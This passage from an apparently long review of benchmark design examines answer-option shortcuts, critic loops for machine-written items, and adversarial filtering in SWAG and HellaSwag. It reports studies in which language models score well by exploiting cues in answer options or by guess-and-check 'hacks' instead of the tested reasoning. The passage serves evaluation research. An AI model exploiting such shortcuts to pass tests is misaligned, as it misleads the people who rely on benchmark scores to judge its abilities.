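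A prompted probe is closer to an ordinary evaluation, in which the model hasn't trained on the benchmark's own items. A trained probe picks up patterns that today's models may not exploit but that a later model, or one trained on similar items, might. These patterns also matter for a critic loop, because applying the same repair to every item can easily create one that can't be seen in any single item.

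### Why one probe gives only a lower bound

No probe, prompted or trained, can establish that the options give nothing away. With two options the argument is short enough to give in full. Let u and v be the options in the order in which the solver sees them, with the correct one placed first half of the time. Let P(u, v) be the probability of that pair when the correct option comes first, and Q(u, v) its probability when the correct option comes second. The best strategy is to answer "first" whenever P is larger and "second" whenever Q is larger. Its accuracy is

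½ Σ max(P, Q) = ½ (1 + TV(P, Q)),

where the sum runs over all pairs and TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of |P − Q|. The step from left to right uses the identity max(P, Q) = ½(P + Q) + ½|P − Q|. TV is 0 if the two orderings look exactly alike and 1 if no pair could ever come from both.

Suppose right and wrong options differ only in length, and the right one is longer in 70% of items. The pair "long, short" has probability 0.7 under P and 0.3 under Q, and the pair "short, long" has the reverse. TV is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, and the best possible accuracy is 70%, which a solver gets by always choosing the longer option.

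No probe can exceed this limit except by luck on a finite test, and a given probe may fall short of it. With two options, the chance-corrected score is 2a − 1, which by the formula above is at most TV. A probe that scores 60% therefore shows that TV is at least 0.2, but a score of 50% is compatible with any value of TV.

Chandak and colleagues repeated their training with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, but on the ten-option benchmarks it failed to learn even the training items. Someone who tested only with DeBERTa might have concluded that the MMLU-Pro options contained no shortcut.

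TV also covers more than surface cues. P and Q describe the full text of the options, so they include anything a perfectly informed solver could use, such as whether an option is true. Given "spiders eat insects" and "spiders eat grass", anyone who knows about spiders can pick the first without seeing the question. A high choices-only score therefore shows that a solver can answer without the question, but not that it can answer without knowledge.

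### Is a right answer without the question always a shortcut?

One of Ovcharov's items is a borderline case. It asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a distractor reads "perform various everyday transactions". The two Ukrainian adjectives look alike, but only the first is in the Civil Code's phrase. Someone who knows the code can recognize the correct phrase without reading the question, which takes legal knowledge but not the ability to apply a rule to a case. Ovcharov counts such items against the benchmark, which is fair if the exam should test reasoning but rather harsh if it should test familiarity with the code.

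A solver may also infer the missing question from the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues had models write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 reached the keyed answer through a question that one of the options could answer. The invented question meant the same as the original in 42% of them, so models do sometimes reconstruct the question, but this can't explain every success. In the later study of reasoning models, they read the models' written reasoning. When a model tried to guess the question and then got the item right, its guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 77% on MMLU. When it got the item wrong, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

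This gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A model could first choose copper because it stands out and only then think of a question that copper answers. This would produce the same gap, because the model's question would tend to match the original when the choice was right and miss when it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues also checked the reasoning by planting cues such as duplicate options. The models mentioned these cues in their written reasoning, so they were not hiding cues of that sort. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as soft evidence, which seems about right.

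*BenchMarker*, which Balepur and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, turns the distinction into a rule. Three strong models see only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. A judge model compares the guess with the real question. The item has a shortcut if

the answer is right AND the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one,

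with a majority vote over the three models. The rule makes a large difference on TruthfulQA, where the models chose correctly from the options on 83% of the items but only 6% counted as shortcuts.

To validate the judge, Balepur and colleagues collected human labels for 271 items. The best judge, GPT-5, agreed with 82% of the labels. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 64%, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance as k corrects accuracy. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and GPT-5 reached 0.61. The human annotators only decided whether the guessed question matched the real one, so the kappa supports the judge's comparison of questions but provides little evidence about the rule's assumption that a matching question means honest reasoning.

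A blind guess that happens to be right also satisfies the rule. If three models guessed independently, at least two would be right on about 16% of four-option items and about 3% of ten-option items. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models don't guess independently and often infer the question. But *BenchMarker* reports the same shortcut rate, 12%, for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Since MMLU-Pro's ten-option items allow fewer lucky guesses, it could have more real shortcuts than MMLU, which would agree better with the trained probe.

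### Whether solvers use the cue when they have the question

A solver that can use a cue when it has nothing else may not use it once it sees the question. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on inference items that a model had labelled correctly either from the hypothesis alone or from a simple count of words. They kept the hypothesis and rewrote the other text so that the correct label changed. For instance, a premise that put a girl and her ox in a green field might be rewritten to put them in the Sahara, which would change the hypothesis "a girl is riding her ox in a desert" from false to true. A model that relied on the hypothesis would have kept its old label.

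Across 600 edited items, a model with the full input predicted the new label at least 75% of the time for every type of change except "open" to "true", where it did so 42% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might be ignoring the context, but does not prove that they do.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a distractor for the other. They turned each pair into two items with the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. A solver that looks only at the options must give the same answer to both items, so it gets exactly one right.

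The search produced 820 questions. Twelve models from 2024 and earlier ranked in almost the same order on these as on the original benchmarks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt (1 would mean an identical order). So no model's rank depended mainly on cues in the options. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve relied on the options to a similar degree, so the result is weaker evidence about the scores. The result is also two years old, and the models that get the most from the options in Ovcharov's tests are much newer.

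A check that takes less work is to give each question another question's options. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses this as a control. The score should then drop to chance if the model depends on the question, but would stay the same if it works from the options alone.

### Auditing how the solver got there

Many hard science benchmarks have no answer options that could give the answer away, but a solver can still reach it without using the skill being tested. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audits written solutions for such shortcuts. It counts a correct solution as "hacked" if, at an essential step, the solution replaces the reasoning that the problem targets with search, guessing or something similar, and never independently establishes the answer. Trying out candidates is acceptable if the method is accepted and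 covers every case, but recalling a likely answer and checking that it fits one of the conditions counts as hacking.

In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem called for a derivation from number theory. Many readers would call it a sensible method, and the verdict depends on what experts think the problem is meant to test.

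Hacks made up 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Among answers that had earned credit on the harder problems, the share that were hacks ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. PHYBench had one of the lowest rates although it is a hard physics set, possibly because its answers are formulas, which are harder to find by trial and error than whole numbers.

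These figures come from a panel of three models, and the panel is far from perfect. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, it agreed with them 75.4% of the time and found 61.2% of the hacks they had confirmed. It also flagged about 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more hacks than it invented. Whether this holds depends on how common hacks are. If the true rate is h, a panel with these error rates reports on average

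0.61h + 0.17(1 − h),

which is less than h only when h is above roughly 0.30. At a true rate of 10% it would report 21%. The error rates evidently vary, since the panel flagged almost nothing on textbook problems, but for the models with few hacks "lower bound" is too strong.

Ren and colleagues' prompt experiment avoids part of this difficulty because it compares the same models under different instructions. They told three strong models not to use such methods and allowed them to decline problems. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of correct, hack-free answers fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost accuracy had come from solutions that the panel had already flagged, although some hack-free solutions were lost too.

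### Cues that the tests miss

A test that hides one part of an item cannot find a cue that depends on how that part relates to another. In the wind-speed item from earlier, for example, the correct option, "wind-speed recorder", repeats words from the question. A choices-only probe hides the question, so it may well miss this repetition. The shortcut rule in *BenchMarker* would then miss it too, because it requires a right answer from the options alone. The toolkit also checks items against 19 rules of good writing, some of them meant to prevent giveaways, and that check might catch the repetition.

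Pairs of questions with the same options don't solve this. If each correct option repeats words from its own question, a solver that matches words gets both items right and seems to be reading carefully. An audit of the written solution could also miss the shortcut, since a solver can match the words and then write a sound sentence about how weather stations measure wind. The audit by Ren and colleagues also treats the elimination of answer options as legitimate, so it wasn't built for such cues. A program that counts shared words would catch the repetition, but only because someone had already thought of this cue.

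Feng and colleagues built an extreme version to show this. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and the combination determined the label. A with B meant "true", A with F meant "false" and A with D meant "open", with similar rules for the other words. Each code word on its own was compatible with all three labels, so a model that saw only one sentence could learn nothing from it. A model that saw both sentences could label every item without understanding either.

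Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI data. A model trained on the hypotheses alone labelled 70.1% correctly. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it reached 74.6%, solving 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". Children near a camera are usually smiling in the training data, so the model answered "false". A person reading the items one at a time would be unlikely to notice this pattern, because each item looks normal and the pattern only appears across many.

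## Do critic loops make items harder, and is the added difficulty real?

Developers of critic loops seldom run the partial-input tests described above. They more often report that models score lower on the audited items, because measuring scores requires only a few solvers and the answer key. But a lower score can also mean that the items are faulty, as the atomic-number question showed.

### Machine-written items without a critic loop

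Gill and colleagues provide a baseline with their machine-written versions of CondaQA and DROP. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, further model calls checked them against the guidelines, and they kept the first question that passed every check. The checks included whether a CondaQA question restated the negation and whether a DROP question needed more than one part of the passage. The generator never received the objections, so this was filtering without a loop.

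The researchers compared the difficulty of machine-written and human-written questions about the same passages. They used only machine-written questions that one of them had judged valid. Three people then answered each of these questions, and a question stayed in the set if at least two of them agreed. In the table, the CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap with the keyed answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

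| Solver | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, machine-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the machine-written questions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained only 3 points on CondaQA, and two of the other models gained more than it did on DROP, so the gains don't seem to come simply from a model doing well on its own questions.

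The results vary more across models under a stricter measure, which credits a solver only if it answers a CondaQA question correctly for a bundle of four passages, the original and three edited versions. Three models still did better on the machine-written bundles, by 6 to 11 points. Qwen did about equally well on both sets, and Llama fell from 51.2% on the human-written bundles to 36.4% on the machine-written ones. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of any model on the human-written CondaQA questions and the highest on the machine-written ones. But the sets were small (the percentages are consistent with a total of about 44 bundles), so the models' ranking would probably change somewhat between any two samples.

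The DROP gap may overstate the loss of difficulty. The machine-written questions had passed a validity check and a test of human agreement, which remove confusing items and so tend to raise scores. The original DROP writers also had to produce questions that BiDAF, an early reading model, could not answer, while GPT-4 Turbo had no such requirement. The human-written sample also seems to have been unusually hard. Gill and colleagues report other scores on original DROP questions, 84.3 for o3-mini and 70.9 for Llama, that are well above those in the table. Compared with these scores, the machine-written questions were easier by only about 7 points for o3-mini and 4 for Llama.

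The difficulty of the human-written questions still appears to be real. People score 91.9% on CondaQA and 96.4 on DROP, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the models' errors.

It is unclear why the machine-written questions were easier. Gill and colleagues suspect that their prompts contributed by splitting the writing into small steps, each with its own check. This made more of the questions valid but may also have made them simpler and more alike. A critic that only enforces guidelines could have the same effect.

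### What changed when LiveClin added a critic

*LiveClin* provides the most direct test of a critic's effect on difficulty through an ablation, a comparison of a system with and without one of its parts. Wang and colleagues had physicians, the generator alone, and the generator with the critic write questions about 200 random case reports. Physicians then judged whether the questions were accurate. To measure difficulty, the researchers counted "trivial" questions, those that GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro all answered correctly.

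| Question writer | Accurate, according to physicians | Trivial | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 92.5% | 38.5% | $4,534 |
| Generator alone | 84.5% | 16.5% | $35 |
| Generator and critic | 93.0% | 5.5% | $222 |

With the critic, the share of trivial questions fell by two thirds and the share of inaccurate ones by more than half. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests they come from samples of 200 questions. If so, trivial questions fell from 33 to 11 and inaccurate ones from 31 to 14, and changes of this size would rarely arise by chance.

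Together, the two results are evidence that the added difficulty didn't come from broken questions. If wrong answer keys had made the questions harder, accuracy would have fallen as the trivial questions disappeared.

The argument can be made exact. Let A be the share of accurate questions and T the share of trivial ones. The share of questions that are accurate and also not trivial must lie between

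A − T and min(A, 1 − T).

The share of accurate questions that at least one of the three models missed is between 68.0% and 83.5% for the generator alone, and between 87.5% and 93.0% with the critic. The lower limits assume that every trivial question is accurate, and the upper limits assume that as many trivial questions as possible are inaccurate. The share therefore rose by at least 4 points, however the errors were distributed. The true gain is probably closer to 20 points, because a question is usually accurate when all three models agree with the key.

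The physicians' verdicts are imperfect. When physicians also received a report from the separate judge model, with evidence from the case, they accepted 89.5% of the questions instead of 93.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to subtle flaws that physicians would otherwise have overlooked. Using the 89.5% figure lowers the lower limit for the critic's questions to 84.0%. This is still just above the upper limit for the generator alone, which would probably fall too if physicians checked its questions the same way.

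The physician-written questions were the easiest of all, the reverse of the result for CondaQA and DROP. Those two datasets came from careful research projects designed to make reading hard for models. The physicians in the ablation spent about 1.9 hours on each case report. In that time they had to write several questions with ten options each, and nine plausible wrong answers per question are hard for anyone to write. The difficulty of human-written items therefore depends on who wrote them and how much time they had.

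"Trivial" is also a narrow measure, since it counts only the easiest questions. If the three models each answered a share p of the questions correctly and their errors were independent, the trivial share would be p³, and a fall from 16.5% to 5.5% would correspond to a fall in p from about 55% to 38%. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so these values are only an illustration. All three models are also far behind those of late 2026, so a question that one of them missed may be easy for a current model.

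### Who judged the difficulty to be clinical

The harder questions might have been harder for an artificial reason, so Wang and colleagues asked 20 licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, to investigate. The physicians received pairs of question sets from before and after a workflow change, in which a trivial question had become non-trivial. One physician named the main reason the question had become harder, a senior colleague reviewed the choice, and they revised it until they agreed.

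There were 23 such changes at the step that added the critic. The physicians attributed 16 of them to longer chains of reasoning, such as having to work out an intermediate finding before choosing a treatment. They attributed 10 to better distractors, where credible but subtly wrong options had replaced implausible ones. These counts total 26, so some changes evidently had both causes.

The paper's headline figure, that clinically relevant factors accounted for more than 80% of the changes, pools the 23 changes with 44 from a different comparison, between questions by physicians and questions by the generator alone. The most common cause in that comparison, behind 22 of the 44 changes, was that the generator had kept incomplete or noisy information from the case. The researchers count this as realistic because doctors have to make decisions under uncertainty. But incomplete information can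 also leave the answer open, and two physicians reading the finished question may not always agree with a third about whether it does.

The study's design probably favours the clinical explanation as well. The published procedure doesn't mention hiding which set was newer, and the instructions asked for the factor behind an increase in difficulty. The physicians also looked only at questions that had stopped being trivial, rather than sampling all hard questions to see how many were hard for a bad reason. Their findings make it plausible that the critic added real clinical reasoning, but the 80% is a rough figure.

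### Fewer trivial questions, but how many shortcuts?

The multiplication example showed that a question can be easy without containing a shortcut. A question that does contain one can still count as non-trivial if one weak model misses it. For example, if the correct option is always the most carefully qualified of the ten, a strong model may use that pattern to find the answer while Claude 3.5 Haiku does not.

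The 10 changes that involved better distractors come closest to evidence about shortcuts. A solver can cross out an implausible distractor without studying the patient, so replacing it removes that shortcut. But the new options as a set may reveal as much about the answer as the old ones, or more, because the generator had the correct answer when it rewrote them and could have introduced a difference in style or length.

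Wang and colleagues do not report testing models on the answer options alone, or on the questions without the case. Their example suggests why the second test would be useful. It starts with a 30-year-old woman's knee pain and develops over six questions into metastatic bone cancer. The fourth question states that she has a high-grade malignant bone tumour and asks for the standard first-line chemotherapy for this type of sarcoma. Anyone who remembers the textbook regimen can answer without her history or scans. That takes medical knowledge, but the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can combine evidence as a case unfolds.

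The ablation produced question sets with and without the critic from the same reports, so a choices-only test on both would show which set's answers are easier to guess from the options alone.

### A critic that made items easier

Yoa and colleagues found that the critic had the opposite effect on scores in their text anomaly protocol. They built one benchmark with the full protocol, in which an orchestrator checks the teacher's problems, and another with only the teacher and the student. GPT-4o played all the roles. Four models then solved both versions and reviewed the problems for quality.

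| Solver and reviewer | Score without critic | Score with critic | Approved without critic | Approved with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 72.4% | 38.1% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 71.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 72.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 72.4% | 66.0% | 88.3% |

Yoa and colleagues conclude that the teacher, when its work went unchecked, made problems difficult by making them confusing. They illustrate this with a rejected item in which the solver must find the phrase that doesn't fit a passage. Both "literary impressionism" and "hyperrealism" were loosely connected to the context, so it was debatable which one was out of place. Two of three strong models missed the keyed answer.

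This explanation is plausible, but all the reviewers were models. Gemini approved almost everything in both versions, so its ratings are little help in comparing them. GPT-4o was reviewing problems it had written itself, and it rejected 13% of those from the full protocol, even though a GPT-4o orchestrator had already checked them. A panel of human reviewers would have given much firmer evidence.

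The results from the two loops are compatible because the critics had different roles. In *LiveClin*, the critic raises difficulty by sending back questions it judges too easy. In the anomaly protocol, the student's successes drive difficulty up, and the orchestrator mostly restrains the teacher. Whether a critic makes items harder therefore depends on its criteria and on what the generator would do without it.

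### How much of the escalation is real?

The anomaly protocol as a whole made problems much harder. Yoa and colleagues compared the first valid version of each problem with the final one, using twelve solvers and four generator models. The average score in their table falls from 77% to 49%, a drop of 28 points. (Their text gives about 37.3 percentage points, which is closer to the relative decline.) Models from all four families scored lower, so the added difficulty was not merely due to a quirk of the student that had helped to select the problems. But wrong keys and ambiguous wording would also lower every family's scores, so this doesn't show that the problems were sound.

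The loop's rules raise some doubt about that. The orchestrator's prompt for checking harder variants includes an instruction to "be lenient" and accept problems with minor imperfections, but the prompt for the initial easy problem does not. The check is therefore less strict at the stage where the teacher is most likely to write something ambiguous.

GPT-4o scored 72% on the benchmark for which it was the student. Problems enter that benchmark because the student fails them, so GPT-4o should have done very badly if those failures were lasting. Its score shows that it can solve a good part of the benchmark.

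The scores on one of the seven tasks look especially odd. The solver reads five sentences and says whether they are in a coherent order, so a coin flip would be right half the time. On the problems that Gemini 2.0 Flash generated, GPT-4o scored 6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a valid answer each time, reversing its answers would raise its score to 99%.

Ordinary difficulty doesn't explain such a result, since a solver that finds a yes-or-no question too hard ends up near 50%. Perhaps models tend to call any fluent paragraph coherent, and the loop kept the scrambled paragraphs that they missed. Nearly every key would then be "incoherent", and a solver could do very well by always giving that answer. Or perhaps many of the keys are wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best average on this task over the four benchmarks, but its score of 55% is about what guessing would give.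 That is weak support for Yoa and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have a specialised strength.

Yoa and colleagues also sorted the variants of each problem into four tiers, from "easy" to "impossible". Average accuracy fell at every step, from 83.9% to 83.3%, 80.7% and 70.9% for problems written by GPT-4o. This analysis covers only problems that reached the last tier, and under the protocol the teacher writes a harder variant after the student has solved the current one. The lower tiers therefore contain problems the student had just answered correctly, which is not necessarily true of the last tier. This selection would produce some decline, mostly at the final step, even if the variants were equally difficult.

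The paper defines a problem's difficulty as the probability that the student fails it, given that the problem is valid. This definition is sensible, but in practice "valid" means that the orchestrator approved the problem, so any ambiguity the orchestrator misses counts as difficulty.

Zhong and colleagues, whose loop turns finished reports into open investigations, report no comparison between cases with and without the audit. In their human check of finished cases, 3 of the 20 biomedical cases failed because the context lacked enough background and key facts to guide a hypothesis, while all 40 cases from finance and social science passed on this criterion. The critic looks for leaks, and deleting text to stop them may have left too little to reason from, which would make the cases harder in the wrong way.

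Biomedicine was also the field in which experts and the automatic judge agreed least about the ranking of models, with a Kendall's tau of 0.53, compared with 0.97 in finance. Thin contexts could be part of the reason, since it is hard to judge which of two hypotheses is better supported when facts are missing. Zhong and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and 3 cases out of 20 are too few to support a conclusion.

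### Using human answers to tell hard from ambiguous

Model scores alone cannot distinguish a hard item from a faulty one. Human answers help if the people differ in skill. Item response theory, which test designers use for school and professional exams, estimates each item's difficulty, the ability level at which a person has an even chance of answering correctly. It also estimates the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

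In the usual two-parameter version, a person with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the difficulty and a is the discrimination. Take an item with b = 1. If a = 2, a person with θ = 0 has a 12% chance and a person with θ = 2 has an 88% chance, so the item is hard but rewards skill. If a = 0.2, their chances are 45% and 55%. The item is then close to a coin flip for both of them, as one would expect if the wording were ambiguous. With a wrong key, a can even be negative, because the people who know the subject are the ones who reject the keyed answer.

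GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all scored between 71.9% and 72.9% on the anomaly problems that GPT-4o generated. Five models from four families are unlikely to be equally good at reasoning about texts. They may share a ceiling because, in about a quarter of the problems, the answer keys mark an option that no careful reader would choose. The similar averages could also be a coincidence, and we would need the models' answers to individual problems to tell which explanation is right.

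*LiveClin* has better evidence, since 78 physicians answered part of the test. Three attending physicians and three more senior chief physicians, all from the relevant specialty, answered each of 100 cases. The chief physicians did best, the attending physicians did slightly worse, and both groups were ahead of most models. Because the more senior doctors scored higher, the questions probably measure something that doctors learn. The top model's score of 35.7% overstates the difficulty, because a case counts as correct only if every question in it is answered correctly. With 4.69 questions per case and independent errors, that score would correspond to getting about 80% of single questions right.

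These physicians answered the finished benchmark, after the critic, the judge and the human reviewers had done their work, so the comparison can't show what the critic contributed. Measuring that would require physicians to answer both the drafts and the revised questions, with no physician seeing two versions of the same question. If the revision lowered the models' scores and left the chief physicians' scores unchanged, the added difficulty would be useful. If the chief physicians also did worse and began to disagree with one another, the critic would have made the questions less clear.

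*AdvScore* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a score for whole datasets. It uses item response theory to place people and models on a common scale of ability. A dataset scores high if people tend to answer its questions correctly and models tend to miss them, and if the questions separate strong solvers from weak ones. Questions on which skilled people disagree lower the score, since they are likely to be ambiguous. The researchers applied it to 9,347 human responses and the predictions of ten language models, and tracked how the gap between people and models changed from 2020 to 2024.

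Such a score would help evaluate a critic loop, but it needs many human answers, which are expensive when the questions require specialists. It would also miss many shortcuts. If physicians answer a question from knowledge and a model answers it from superficial cues in the options, both get it right and the question looks easy.

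## What happened when earlier datasets were filtered against a model?

Before language models could write useful objections, researchers used classifiers to catch giveaways in machine-written answer options. The best-known datasets built this way date from 2018 and 2019, so there has been enough time to see how well they held up.

### SWAG and its style filter

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 items from video captions. The solver reads a caption and the opening words of the next one, then chooses among four endings. If a woman has just sat down at a piano on stage, the right ending has her nervously put her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually comes from the real next caption, so a person wrote it, while a small language model wrote the wrong ones. A solver might therefore succeed just by telling human text from machine text. To prevent this, the researchers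 invented adversarial filtering:

1. The language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the item starts with nine of them.
2. A program splits the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. A classifier, the discriminator, learns from the training items to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In each test item, the program replaces two wrong endings that the discriminator rejects easily with unused ones that it finds more convincing.
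5. The program makes a new random split and repeats the process until the discriminator stops getting worse.

A wrong ending counts as easy when the discriminator scores the real ending higher. Its replacement must be another wrong ending that the discriminator scores higher than the one it replaces.

The discriminator combined four small models that used stylistic features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings and removed gibberish. People answered 88% of the finished items correctly, and the best model answered fewer than 60% correctly.

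That gap lasted about two months, until *BERT* (2018) introduced a Google language model in October 2018 that beat SWAG's best baseline by 27.1 percentage points. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists BERT at 86.3% and its successor RoBERTa at 89.9%, slightly above the human score.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it. When they trained it on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%, compared with 86.7% when the context was included. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on complete items. BERT had apparently learned to recognise machine-written text by differences that the four style models could not detect.

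### A stronger filter and a better writer

A stronger discriminator alone would not have kept SWAG difficult. When the researchers reran the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%. The filter could only choose among the available candidates, and too few of them passed for human writing. With endings from OpenAI's original GPT, BERT-Large's accuracy fell below 30%.

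For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. They also added how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. On these articles, BERT-Large's accuracy settled at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, probably because longer endings have more places for a telltale mistake. They chose two sentences as a compromise.

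The filter also favoured wrong endings that were not clearly wrong, so some of the difficulty it produced was probably ambiguity. Just after filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video items, but people scored only 60%. Workers then flagged generated endings that sounded realistic, and the researchers replaced these and kept the items with the most agreement. On the finished video items, people scored 94% and BERT-Large scored 51.7%.

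The finished dataset has 70,000 items. On the roughly 10,000 set aside for testing, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%, the best result of any model tested. To estimate how long this gap would last, the researchers built versions of the WikiHow items with weaker filters. When BERT-Base did the filtering, BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters, scored 63%. They concluded that a solver stronger than the filter has an advantage but still does not solve the task. Extrapolating from computing requirements, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years on a single graphics processor unless algorithms improved.

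They acknowledged that future models might succeed by finding spurious patterns, and proposed rebuilding the benchmark with the latest generator and discriminator whenever models solved it.

### From HellaSwag to GoldenSwag

By 2025, Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 92% on HellaSwag. When Chizhov, Nee and colleagues removed the context in *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Qwen still chose the right ending about 70% of the time. The models they tested gave the same answer with and without the context on an average of 68% of items. Many of these unchanged answers were wrong, so memorised answer keys cannot be the main explanation.

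The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet inspect the 10,042 items of the public validation set. It judged the right ending to be nonsense in 1.5% of items, but found at least one nonsensical wrong ending in 84.5%. Each item has three wrong endings and one right one, which explains only a little of the difference. When Claude considered every ending implausible, two large models still picked the one marked correct 70% to 83% of the time, presumably because it was the least strange.

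Chizhov and colleagues then cut the set down to GoldenSwag:

| Reason for removing items | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content, or nonsense or bad grammar in the context or right ending | 4,261 | 5,781 |
| Bad grammar in a wrong ending | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Disputed key, several good endings or none | 695 | 3,111 |
| Uneven lengths | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of ten models correct without the context | 1,076 | 1,525 |

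The last filter guarantees a low score on the test it uses. At least four of the ten models get each remaining item wrong when they cannot see the context, so the ten models' average score without it cannot exceed 60%. The smaller models fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet Chandak and colleagues' trained probe scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

These results are compatible because the untrained models and the trained probe can use different cues. Suppose the most fluent ending is the right answer in 60% of items, and traces of machine style reveal the right answer in 90%, independently of fluency. If a developer deletes every item that fluency solves, a solver that picks the most fluent ending will score 0% on the rest, but one that recognises machine style will still score 90%. Real cues overlap, so the deletion would usually weaken the second cue somewhat. But in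 the items left after GoldenSwag's filtering, the right endings still come from people and the wrong ones from GPT.

Filtering can also reverse a cue, so that it marks a wrong answer. In the example, the most fluent ending is now always wrong, so a solver that learns this can rule it out. GoldenSwag's length filter has a similar effect. It removed every item whose endings differed in length by more than 30%, and items with a difference between 15% and 30% if the longest ending was right. In any remaining item with a difference above 15%, the longest ending is therefore always wrong. A trained probe could learn this rule, but it eliminates only one of four options and can account for only a small part of the 93%.

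The rise from 87% to 93% may simply reflect which items survived. WikiHow supplied about 68% of the validation items but 98.2% of GoldenSwag, since nearly all the video items had ungrammatical contexts. If the trained probe scored 93% on WikiHow items and 74% on video items, its average on the original set would be

0.68 × 93% + 0.32 × 74% ≈ 87%.

It would then score about 93% on GoldenSwag without any new cue. This split is hypothetical, but it fits Chizhov and colleagues' finding that removing the context lowers models' scores more on the video items. The two totals therefore show that the cleaning left the right endings very easy to separate from the wrong ones, but not that it created shortcuts.

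Filtering against patterns that a solver can learn works better, but also has limits. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos. More than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". The researchers used hand-written rules targeting such patterns to remove 54% of the questions. A model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0% without the video, down from 44.7%, while its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%.

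Filtering increased the difference between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. But training still raised the score without the video by 11.7 points on the filtered set, compared with 18.8 on the original, so a good part of the learnable pattern had survived.

### People writing questions to fool a model

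Other researchers kept a model as the adversary but had people write the items. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), annotators received a passage and a label, such as "true" or "false", and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Other people checked the successful attempts. The first round targeted BERT, and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models whose training data included earlier rounds.

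*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this method into a public platform. They report that models scoring above 90% on SNLI could not exceed 50% on the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI. By the later rounds, annotators fooled the models in fewer than one in ten attempts.

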